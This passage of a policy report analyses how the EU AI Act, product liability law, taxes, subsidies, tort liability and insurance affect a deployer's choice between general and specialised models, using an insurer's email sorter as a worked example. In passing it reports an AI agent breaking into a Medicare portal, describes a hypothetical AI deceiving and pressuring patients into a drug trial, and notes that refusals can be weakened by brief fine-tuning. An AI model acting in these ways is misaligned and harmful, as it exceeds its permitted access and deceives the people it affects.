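The result applies only to the service the insurer tested. *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared companies that host the same open models. On a short mathematics test, Llama 3.3 70B scored between 40% and 75% depending on the host, and more expensive hosts didn't reliably give better answers. All the hosts scored 100% on a simple sentiment test, which is encouraging for the insurer. But the cheapest host that met the researchers' standards changed in 4 of 17 cases within 13 days, so an insurer that uses a hosted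 open model should repeat its tests regularly.

When He and colleagues required statistical confidence that a cheaper host was nearly as accurate as the best one, the median saving fell from 55% to 46%.

Some emails are too rare for this kind of test. If one in a thousand reports a death, the insurer receives about ten a month and would need three months to collect even 29. The insurer would do better to send any email that mentions a death straight to a person.

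## Do rules push deployers toward general or specialised models?

The EU AI Act gives the insurer little reason to prefer a general or a specialised model. The insurer's duties depend mainly on what its system is for, and switching from a frontier model to a weaker one doesn't reduce them. Rules requiring proof that a product works for one stated purpose favour narrow products, although these may still contain general models. A purchasing rule that Relins and Birks propose for British policing would favour specialised models directly.

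### Duties on developers

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must document how they trained and tested each model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

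An insurer that calls a model through an API has none of these duties, though it may pay for them through higher prices. If compliance raised the price of a 1-cent request by 1%, the specialised model in the earlier example would still need about 604,000 requests a month to break even, down from 611,000.

Many small models count as general-purpose too. The Commission usually counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Training a model with a billion weights typically takes about that much computation, so the test covers many of the open models that an insurer might fine-tune. The Commission makes an exception for models that meet the test but lack significant generality. A classifier trained from scratch on claim emails would fall far below the training threshold.

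Developers of free, open-source models may be exempt from the documentation duties unless the model is among the most advanced. This makes open models cheaper to publish, but an insurer that builds on one can't count on getting the information that a closed model's developer has to provide.

### Duties on sensitive uses

The Act's stricter requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those for choosing job candidates or scoring people's credit. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document it, allow for human oversight and show that it is accurate enough.

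These duties do not appear to apply to the insurer's email sorter. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify risk assessment and pricing as high-risk for life and health insurance, but not for motor and home insurance. Claims management is not high-risk either, even for health insurance. The Commission published the draft for comment in May 2026, and the guidelines won't be binding even when final.

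Systems that classify emergency calls are also on the high-risk list. Such a system could run on the same model as the insurer's sorter and, like the sorter, return one of twelve labels. It would be high-risk whichever model it used.

The high-risk duties have not yet begun. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the EU postponed them partly because technical standards were late. Duties for the listed uses, such as hiring and life insurance pricing, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards that companies can use to show compliance, so a life insurer choosing a pricing model now can't be sure what compliance will cost.

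### Does the Act favour an API over fine-tuning?

The Act would push deployers towards general models if fine-tuning a model made the insurer its legal developer but calling the same model through an API did not. The Commission largely removed this problem in guidelines it published in July 2025. According to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a change meets this test if it used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

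Suppose the insurer takes an open model trained on 15 trillion tokens and fine-tunes it on 500 emails of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times. For a given model, the computing power needed rises roughly in line with the number of training tokens, so the insurer's share of the original is about

$$\frac{500 \times 1{,}000 \times 3}{15 \times 10^{12}} = 10^{-7}$$

or one ten-millionth. To reach a third, the insurer would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, the equivalent of 5 billion emails. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below the threshold. A company that does cross it has to document only its own changes and the new training data, not the whole model.

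What counts as a significant change depends on the case, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, so some uncertainty remains. If a cautious insurer spent $5,000 on legal advice before fine-tuning, the break-even volume would rise from 611,000 to about 634,000. This would favour the API slightly, but the effect is much smaller than that of upkeep.

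Computing power is also a poor guide to whether a modification makes a model more dangerous. A company that removed dangerous abilities from an open model with Lee and colleagues' most durable unlearning method could take on a developer's duties, because the method needs more than half as much computing power as training from scratch. A company that weakened the model's refusals with ten harmful examples, as Qi and colleagues did, would stay far below the threshold. The Commission could still judge that change significant, because the threshold is only a rule of thumb.

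For high-risk uses, calling an API doesn't avoid a provider's duties. Under Article 25 of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, official text as amended in July 2026), a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that sends CVs to a general AI system through an API and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes a provider because it uses the system for recruitment, even though it hasn't changed the model. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

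The table applies these rules to two tools that the insurer might build.

| What the insurer builds | Duties of a model developer | Duties of a high-risk provider |
|---|---|---|
| Sorter for motor and home claims, by API | None | None under the draft guidelines |
| The same sorter, on a small model it has fine-tuned | None, unless the change is significant | None under the draft guidelines |
| Pricing tool for life insurance, by API | None | Yes, from December 2027 |
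| The same pricing tool, on a small model it has fine-tuned | None, unless the change is significant | Yes, from December 2027 |

The Act gives companies a stronger incentive to buy a finished high-risk product and use it unmodified. A life insurer that buys a pricing tool has only a deployer's duties, which are lighter than a provider's, but it could take on a provider's duties by adapting the tool. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a system for screening job applicants, then feeds it staff records, uses it to decide promotions and adds video analysis. These changes would probably make the retailer a provider. Schnurr considers it less clear whether a company becomes a provider if it only retrains a system on newer data of the same kind or adjusts its scoring. A company that wants legal certainty might do neither, even if retraining would make the system more accurate.

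A company that becomes a provider may also struggle to get information about the system it has built on. Article 25 requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. But the original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

A separate provision requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. A life insurer that downloads an open general-purpose model may therefore need an agreement with a developer it has never dealt with, whereas a customer that buys API access already has a contract to amend.

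### Broad products create more legal risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would also make it harder to sell one system for every purpose. A system would count as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising or examples promote them.

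A software firm that sells insurers a claims sorter can easily avoid this problem, because its instructions, contracts and advertising can all describe the same modest purpose. The rule therefore favours narrow products but not narrow models, since the sorter could run on a frontier model.

A general assistant also gives staff more opportunities to create legal problems. Schnurr describes a company that gives one to all its employees. Its human resources staff still rank job candidates by hand, but some use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates. It is unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. Agents add to the uncertainty because they might do high-risk work that nobody assigned to them. A tool that can only return one of twelve labels avoids most of this uncertainty.

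Small additions to a tool's output can change its legal status. A system in a high-risk area may be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only prepares information for a person's decision. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent changes, explains that pointing someone to relevant data could qualify, but recommending a decision would not. A deployer could lose the exemption by adding one sentence to a general model's prompt asking it to recommend a decision.

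Other duties arise if the insurer moves from sorting emails to answering them. The provider of a chatbot must make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text must usually mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. These duties also apply to specialised chatbots, so they are a reason to restrict a tool's output but not to choose one kind of model over another.

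### Proving that a product works for one purpose

Requiring approval before sale makes a broad product more expensive because the maker has more to prove. Suppose a medical regulator asks a company to show that its device works for its stated purpose. If the device labels X-rays "fracture" or "no fracture", the company can test it on X-rays with known answers, perhaps 1,800 of them, as in the insurer's test. A device with 20 separate purposes might need 20 such tests and 36,000 cases. Free-text answers would add to the cost, because experts would first have to agree on what counts as an error.

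The company therefore has good reason to state one purpose and restrict the device's output to match. It could still use a general model, but it would have to show that the model stays within that purpose and retest it whenever it changes.

These repeated tests can give a specialised model an advantage. Schnurr considers a hiring tool whose vendor replaces the general model inside it with a newer version after the tool has passed its assessment under the EU AI Act. Whether the replacement counts as a substantial modification depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated it. Suppose a high-risk tool had the same costs as the insurer's sorter, and each replacement required a $20,000 reassessment. If replacements came every 16.4 months, the median life of the commercial models in Ku and Siddiqui's sample, reassessment would add about $1,220 a month to the general model's upkeep.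 The break-even volume for a specialised model would then fall from 611,000 to about 476,000.

A company with its own copy of an open model can avoid being forced by its supplier to replace it. However, it would lose some of this advantage if retraining the model on new data also required a reassessment.

The Act also gives companies a reason not to update old systems. Mayer Brown explains that if a system is already in service when the high-risk duties begin, they apply only if its design later changes significantly. A life insurer could put a fine-tuned pricing model into service before December 2027 and avoid the duties for as long as it made no such change, even if the model became outdated. Public bodies have less room to do this, because the European Commission's draft gives 2 August 2030 as the compliance deadline for high-risk systems intended for their use.

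Approving narrow tools one at a time can also miss problems in how they work together. In an example from Schnurr, a hospital uses one system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. A second system uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system then updates it to be more accurate for older patients. Even if the update is an improvement, the other two systems now receive estimates that differ from those their makers tested them on, and the alarm system could get worse without anyone having changed it.

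Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that safety concerns may help explain why many important decisions still rely on simple models. They and their colleagues had earlier listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and make decisions about them, such as estimating insurance risk or the likelihood of a crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, usually regression, which combines a few chosen facts into a prediction. None used transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

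Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety is a major reason for this lag, because it is harder to anticipate how a complex model will behave in use. They add that regulation often enforces this caution, for example when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supervises medical devices. The list can't show how much of the lag is due to regulation. Organisations are slow to change for many other reasons, and regression may predict well enough when there are only a few relevant facts. Some of these decisions may have moved to newer models since the essay appeared.

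A single stated purpose doesn't guarantee that a tool works. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in the tests it was partly detecting that a doctor had already recognised the illness. The tool was narrow enough for researchers to measure how badly it failed, but their measurements helped patients only after hospitals had started using it.

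### A rule for public buyers

Relins and Birks propose a parsimony rule under which a police force would have to choose a narrow tool where one is viable, and otherwise document why a general model was necessary and not merely convenient. They expect that in many cases no narrow tool will be viable, because the training data are missing, the task is too new or development is too expensive.

They doubt that a rule based on high-risk uses would be enough, because the importance of an output can change as it moves through an organisation. An incident summary may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection. Minor uses can also add up. If every officer uses AI to draft reports and summarise evidence, the AI may influence what the whole force knows, even if nobody classes any single use as high-risk.

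If the insurer had to follow the same rule, it could probably keep its general model. A specialised model would cost about $5,500 a month, compared with $100 for a frontier model, and the insurer could reasonably call that prohibitive. Relins and Birks don't set a limit on how much more a buyer should pay for a narrow tool, so another buyer might reach a different conclusion from the same figures.

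The rule could still improve the insurer's decision. To compare the options properly, the insurer would need labelled test emails, and one person could label 1,800 in about 60 hours. If the rule required a real comparison, the insurer couldn't skip this work, and it would have a usable test set whichever model it chose.

The rule's effect also depends on how "narrow" is defined. Relins and Birks classify a system by the model inside it, so a small open model that the insurer has fine-tuned to sort emails seems to count as general. The rule would then favour a classifier trained from scratch, even where labelled examples are scarce and the fine-tuned model would do better. A rule based on least-capability deployment would allow the fine-tuned model if it was the weakest one to pass the test.

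Relins and Birks also propose pausing operational use of general models in policing until researchers have ways to test them on particular police tasks and enough results to judge them. An independent regulator would decide when the evidence was sufficient, and could require new tests when a model changed. They want the pause to come early because a police force will find it hard to give up a tool once it has spent money on it and its staff depend on it.

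During a pause, a police force would have to use a narrow tool or have staff do the work, however cheap general models became. Relins and Birks acknowledge that officers spend a lot of time on paperwork and that general models could bring real benefits, which a pause would delay. The case for a pause is strongest for open-ended work, such as summarising evidence, and weaker for sorting reports into fixed categories, where a force can already measure a general model's errors with labelled examples.

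Some specialised tools in criminal justice, such as facial recognition and predictive policing, have a poor record, so a police force that simply prefers narrow tools could choose one that is easy to measure but unfair. The force should therefore also require the tool to meet a set standard, including for the groups most likely to suffer from its mistakes, and be prepared to use neither kind of model.

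A duty to document the choice could also become a formality, because a manager who has already decided to buy a general model can simply write "no suitable narrow tool available." Relins and Birks similarly warn that without an independent regulator, officials may "safety-wash" decisions they have made for other reasons. The duty would be harder to evade if buyers had to record which alternatives they tested, the results on the same examples, and a date for repeating the comparison. Someone harmed by the system could also use that record as evidence in a lawsuit.

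## Could liability, taxes or subsidies change the choice?

A tax or subsidy could persuade deployers to use specialised models, but for short, routine requests it would have to be several times the price of the request. Liability is better targeted because it depends on harm rather than capability. However, courts would often struggle to link a particular harm to an ability the task didn't need. Existing law and insurance give deployers only weak reasons to choose a narrower model.

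### Costs that fall on other people

When the insurer chooses a general model, it keeps the savings, but other people may bear part of any harm. For example, the Australian government had to set up a task force after OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. Economists call such a cost an externality. The break-even formula omits externalities because it includes only what the insurer itself pays.

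Let *h_g* and *h_s* be the harm that one request to the general or the specialised model can be expected to do to outsiders, minus any compensation the insurer pays them. The specialised model then costs society less above a volume of

$$q^*_{\text{social}} = \frac{F/T + M}{(c_g + h_g) - (c_s + h_s) - \Delta e\,L}$$

Harm affects the break-even volume only through the difference between the two models. If they do equal harm, the volume stays at 611,000 requests a month. If the general model does 1 cent more harm per request, the volume falls to about 289,000. If the specialised model does half a cent more, the volume rises to about 1.4 million, and a subsidy for specialised models would make things worse. This last case is possible because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

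Nobody has measured this difference well. It is probably close to zero for the email sorter but could be large for an agent, except where the harm comes from permissions that a specialised model would also have.

Rare disasters make the estimate especially uncertain. Suppose a deployer sends 100,000 requests a month, and using the general model adds a one in 181,000 chance each year of a disaster that costs outsiders $10 billion. The expected harm is about $55,200 a year, or 4.6 cents per request. No existing test could distinguish that chance from one a hundred times smaller, which would reduce the expected harm to about $552 a year.

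### How large a tax or subsidy would have to be

At 100,000 requests a month, the insurer's general model costs $1,000 and the specialised one $5,600, of which $5,500 is for building and upkeep. To make the specialised model worthwhile, a tax would have to add 4.6 cents to each general-model request, which now costs 1 cent. A subsidy would have to cover $4,600 of the $5,500, or about 84%. Even if the government paid the whole cost of building the model, the insurer would need about 333,000 requests a month for the savings to cover upkeep.

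These figures depend mainly on the invented building and upkeep costs, and the assumptions that the models are equally accurate and prices stay constant. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example, at 100,000 requests a month | Tax needed per request | Share of building and upkeep a subsidy must cover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 cents | 84% |
| Building and upkeep cost half as much | 1.9 cents | 67% |
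| The specialised model makes fewer errors, as in the earlier example, and each costs $5 | 0.9 cents | 16% |
| The general model reasons first, so a request costs 5 cents | 0.6 cents | 11% |
| The general model's price falls 13-fold a year | 5.4 cents | 98% |
| The insurer would otherwise use a mid-tier model at an eighth of a cent | 5.5 cents | Over 99% |

A modest tax could therefore change the choice for a long or difficult request, where the specialised model is already close to paying for itself. For the email sorter, a tax would more likely move the insurer to a mid-tier general model. A tax of 460% of the price, for example, would raise the frontier model's cost to 5.6 cents per request, the same as the specialised model's, but Haiku 4.5 would cost only 0.7 cents. Even with a flat tax of 4.6 cents on every request to a general model, Haiku would be cheaper than the specialised model.

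Switching to the mid-tier model might be a good outcome if that model does much less harm. But the insurer would still be covering a general model, and the elasticities estimated from OpenRouter's data don't show how many deployers would make even this switch.

A tax on tokens would also raise the cost of other uses. For the email sorter, a tax of 4.6 cents per request is about $44 per million tokens. At that rate, a coding agent that uses 5 million tokens in a session would owe about $220, even though its task may need most of the model's abilities.

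Small deployers would pay the tax without changing models. If the insurer handled 10,000 emails a month, its bill would rise from $100 to $560, still about a tenth of what a specialised model costs. The insurer would have to pay the tax or give up the tool, while a larger competitor could afford a specialised model.

The tax would also need a legal definition of a general model. If lawmakers borrowed the training threshold that the European Commission uses for the EU AI Act, the tax would cover many of the small open models that deployers fine-tune, so it would also fall on the specialised alternative. If they instead taxed products by their stated purpose, a product that runs a frontier model but is sold for one narrow task would escape the tax.

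### Strict liability for general, capable and autonomous systems

With a tax, a company pays for every request in advance, whether or not the request causes harm. Under liability, it pays only when harm occurs, so in principle the insurer would owe little for its sorter, while a company that deployed a badly controlled agent would owe a lot.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes the strictest liability for systems that are highly general, highly capable and highly autonomous. American law usually requires an injured person to show that a company was at fault. Under Aguirre's proposal, the companies that build and host such a system would be liable for its harms even if they had been careful. Courts already apply this rule, called strict liability, to abnormally dangerous activities such as transporting explosives. Liability would also be "joint and several", so an injured person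 could claim from any responsible company, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence.

A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system qualifies for one of several safe harbours:

- It is weak, meaning roughly below a human expert at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and limited range of tasks for which its developer designed and trained it.
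- It is passive, with very little ability to act without a person, even after modest changes.
- Its developer used and runs it with little computing power.
- Its developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable.

For most of these, the developer would write a safety argument, and an agency or accredited auditor would have to approve it. For computing power, a credible estimate would be enough.

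The scheme's effect on the insurer's sorter is unclear, because an auditor could judge either the whole sorter or just the frontier model inside it. The sorter is passive because it can only return a label, but the model may not be, since someone could turn it into an agent by connecting tools. If an auditor judged the model alone, its developer would face strict liability and might pass the expected cost on to every customer, including those whose products can do little harm. Aguirre exempts end users but doesn't explain how the scheme would treat a deployer between the developer and the public.

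The rule on computing power would also disadvantage some specialised models. Aguirre counts the computation used to train a larger model towards the total for any smaller model that learns from its outputs. If the insurer distilled its sorter from a frontier model, the sorter could exceed the limit despite being tiny. It would then have to qualify as narrow or passive, which requires an audit a small deployer might not be able to afford.

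Aguirre defines strong generality as a wide scope of application, success at tasks the model wasn't specifically trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. In Aguirre's view, GPT-4 meets this definition, but AlphaFold and self-driving cars don't. A fine-tuned model that sorts emails but can still answer some questions about chemistry is harder to classify, because it has a narrow purpose and fairly broad abilities. The companies involved would have a strong financial interest in how a court classified it.

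Aguirre recognizes that a narrow system can still be unsafe, and suggests stricter scrutiny for an expert virology system even if it is narrow and passive. Aguirre also accepts that liability alone can't prevent large-scale harm, and proposes adding licensing and limits on computing power.

### Punitive damages for disasters too large to compensate

Liability stops deterring further harm once the damages exceed what a company can pay. *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a Noema article by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance, so the company has no financial reason to care whether the system might kill two million.

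Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability directly addresses the main policy problem of frontier AI and should be more than a stopgap until regulators act. Because nobody could pay for the damage from some possible disasters, Weil would have courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, after smaller accidents that share features with such disasters.

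*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil's explanation of the scheme, describes an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures patients into taking part, and some of them become ill. The company was arguably lucky that the system's willingness to deceive came to light in this way and not in a catastrophe. If training and deploying the system had created a one in a million chance of human extinction, the company's total punitive damages should equal a millionth of the value of everything extinction would destroy. Each injured person's share would be

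$$S = N \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}$$

*N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. *C_P* is the person's compensation, and *C_T* is all the harm the company could be expected to compensate. *E_P* measures how closely the person's injury is connected with the risk of disaster. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. *E_A* is the average of this measure over all the compensable harms.

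Suppose *N* is $50 million, *C_T* is $10 million, and a patient receives $200,000 in compensation. If the patient's injury has an average connection with the risk of disaster, the patient also receives $1 million in punitive damages. If the company then halves ordinary injuries without making a disaster less likely, punitive damages per injured patient double and the total stays at $50 million. The company has to reduce the risk of disaster to reduce that total.

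The scheme would make some excess capability expensive. Weil lists breadth of capabilities among the signs of uninsurable risk, along with deception and resistance to being shut down, so a court might calculate a higher *N* for an agent running on a frontier model than for one running on a specialised model. The scheme would barely affect the insurer's sorter, because a misfiled claim has very little connection with any disaster.

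Courts are used to calculating compensation, but *N*, *E_P* and *E_A* are much harder to estimate. Weil suggests that specialists could test whether a model can cause particular kinds of disaster, and how likely it is to do so. Juries would then choose a figure from the range that a reasonable person could have estimated before the accident, but that range could be very wide for a one-in-a-million risk.

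Companies might also concentrate on preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that they could eliminate these warning signs without doing much about the larger risk, and says that the formula should therefore give a lot of weight to the connection between the small accidents and the larger risk. Weil also accepts, in a piece for the Institute for Law & AI, that the approach works poorly if a disaster is unlikely to be preceded by smaller accidents. In a talk advertised by Harvard College (2026), Weil's framework also included compulsory liability insurance, with requirements that rise as a model's potentially dangerous capabilities increase. If deployers had to buy this insurance, it would work much like a tax on excess capability, set by insurers instead of the government.

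All these schemes face the problem of tracing harm to its cause. If an agent leaks customers' addresses, a court may be unable to tell whether the cause was an unneeded ability or a careless permission. Strict liability avoids part of the problem, because a court needs to establish only that the system caused the harm. The deployer can then decide for itself whether a narrower model would reduce its expected payments. But victims can't sue if they never find out which system was involved. If a fraudster uses a retailer's chatbot to write convincing letters, the victims will probably never learn that the chatbot wrote them.

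### What the EU's new directive covers

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable when a defective product injures someone, even if they were not at fault. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so the insurer seems to be one whether it fine-tunes a model or builds its sorter on an API.

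The insurer would rarely have to pay, because the directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of private data. Financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination don't create liability on their own. So a customer whose claim is late because the sorter misfiled it has no case under the directive, and neither does a creditworthy person rejected by ten lenders, though other laws may help them. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is likewise liable without fault if the agent injures somebody, but not if the agent loses a customer's money.

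The directive matters more for systems that can hurt people, such as a robot that gives patients their medicine. Its recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, say that a manufacturer remains liable for harmful behaviour if it designed a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". They also say that a warning label doesn't make a dangerous product safe. Both points could count against a manufacturer that uses a general model in a product with a simple job.

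Other provisions weaken that pressure. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so an injured patient can't win just by showing that a safer, narrower model was available. If a case is too technically complex for the patient to prove that a defect caused the injury, the court must presume that it did once the patient shows that this is likely. Small neural networks can be as hard to explain as large ones, so this rule helps patients who sue over either kind of model and gives manufacturers little reason to specialise.

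The directive could even encourage manufacturers to choose a commercial general model over an open one. If a defective model makes a product unsafe, the injured person can usually claim from both the product's manufacturer and the model's developer. But the directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a manufacturer that builds a specialised product on such a model may be the only company the injured person can sue.

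Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a correction to the directive moved the cutoff date from 9 to 8 December 2026. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. With less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into national law.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Some developers of general models may try to use this defence, because they often discover a model's abilities only after training it. National laws will also differ on whether they allow the defence. Germany is keeping it for most products, while Finland excludes it.

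The directive doesn't cover products that a company is still testing. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal ran on an unreleased model, so the directive probably wouldn't have applied even if the breach had happened in Europe and injured someone. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted them to cover development and testing. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was enough. In the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses how hard it is to divide responsibility among the companies that contribute to one AI product.

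Stanciuc also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. One dangerous ability would be easier to test for than generality, but a rule based on it would have to be updated as new kinds of danger appeared.

### What insurers exclude and price

Insurance could turn an uncertain future liability into a regular premium, which a deployer could compare with the price of a narrower model. Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered its harms by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how that is changing in the United States. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard policy wording introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" a model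 that can create content or responses.

This definition depends on what the model can do. If a company sorts emails with a frontier model, the exclusion could apply even though the software accepts only twelve labels. The exclusion might not cover a classifier trained from scratch, though lawyers could argue about whether a label is a "response". The exclusions are therefore a rare commercial rule that may favour specialised models. They matter little for an email sorter, because misfiled emails seldom cause injury.

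Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quotes a lawyer who has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the AI exclusions. How many insurers apply them is less clear. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

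Insurers are particularly worried that one fault could lead to thousands of identical claims. Lyons gives the example of a camera system that passes an entire batch of defective products. But such a system may be narrow, and perhaps not generative, so an exclusion for generative AI could leave insurers exposed to this risk.

Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers have begun to cover AI explicitly, while American ones concentrate on exclusions. The insurer CFC has added AI coverage to several kinds of policy, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

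Demand for generative AI insurance seems strong. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% were interested in this cover and two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it (Insurance Business, *Businesses push for insurance cover as GenAI risks multiply*). A 10% increase is too little to change which model a deployer uses for routine work. If a retailer pays $20,000 a year for liability insurance, 10% is about $167 a month, while at 100,000 requests a month a specialised model costs $4,600 more than a frontier one.

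Insurers would also need to know how much risk each deployer's system adds. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, lists unequal information and very large possible losses among the main obstacles to insuring generative AI. A deployer knows which tools its agent can use and how well it tested them, but its insurer may not. An insurer could offer lower premiums to deployers that restrict outputs and tools and keep their test results. Those measures cost far less than building a specialised model and are easier for an insurer to check than a model's abilities.

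### Making narrow tools cheaper to supply

Governments or industry groups could make narrow models cheaper instead of making general ones more expensive. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre expects that limits on computing power would lead companies to make smaller systems better and more specialised. He also calls for public and non-profit AI developers, and for certification. Even without such limits, the measures below would make narrow tools easier to build or buy.

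If 62 insurers, each with 10,000 emails a month, shared one specialised sorter, each would pay about $89 a month for building and upkeep and save $90 on requests. If each insurer built its own sorter, it would need a subsidy of about $5,400 a month to get the same result. If the insurers shared only a set of labelled test emails, each could avoid 60 hours of labelling when checking whether a cheaper general model was good enough.

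The main difficulty is that insurers apply labels differently. One may file solicitors' letters as complaints and another as claims, so a shared model could be less accurate than the calculation assumes. Insurers would also have to remove personal details from the emails. Developers could train on a public test and make their models look better than they are, so the organisers would need to keep some of the emails secret. A shared model's mistakes would also affect every insurer that used it.

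**Open base models.** A government could pay for small, well-documented open models that deployers fine-tune. This would save some engineering work, but the insurer would still have to prepare data and connect the model to its software, which account for most of its development cost. Anyone who downloads an open model can also remove its safeguards. Funders could reduce this risk by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, which suits a model meant for office work.

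If developers promised to keep each base model available for 36 months, the insurer could spread its building cost over a longer period. The break-even volume would then fall to about 519,000, from 740,000 at the median life in Ku and Siddiqui's sample. Public buyers could ask for such a promise in their contracts. But the promise would also make general models cheaper to maintain, which would cancel part of the specialised model's gain. Old versions may also lack newer protections against attacks, so developers would have to keep repairing them, and each repair could change the behaviour that customers wanted to keep fixed.

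A developer could sell a scoped version of its general model that does one declared kind of task, such as choosing from a fixed list of labels, and can't use tools or write free text. The developer would do the engineering once for many customers. If the scoped version cost 10% more than the ordinary frontier model, the insurer would pay an extra $100 a month for 100,000 requests, compared with an extra $4,600 for a specialised model.

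Buyers would need to know how a "scoped" model had been restricted. A restriction that limits the model's output to a fixed list of labels is easy to check. If the developer had only trained the model to refuse other requests, users might get around the restriction. If the developer claimed to have removed the model's other abilities, an independent tester would have to try to recover them. Developers could also use scoped versions to justify charging much more for unrestricted access, which would hurt small companies that use one model for many jobs.
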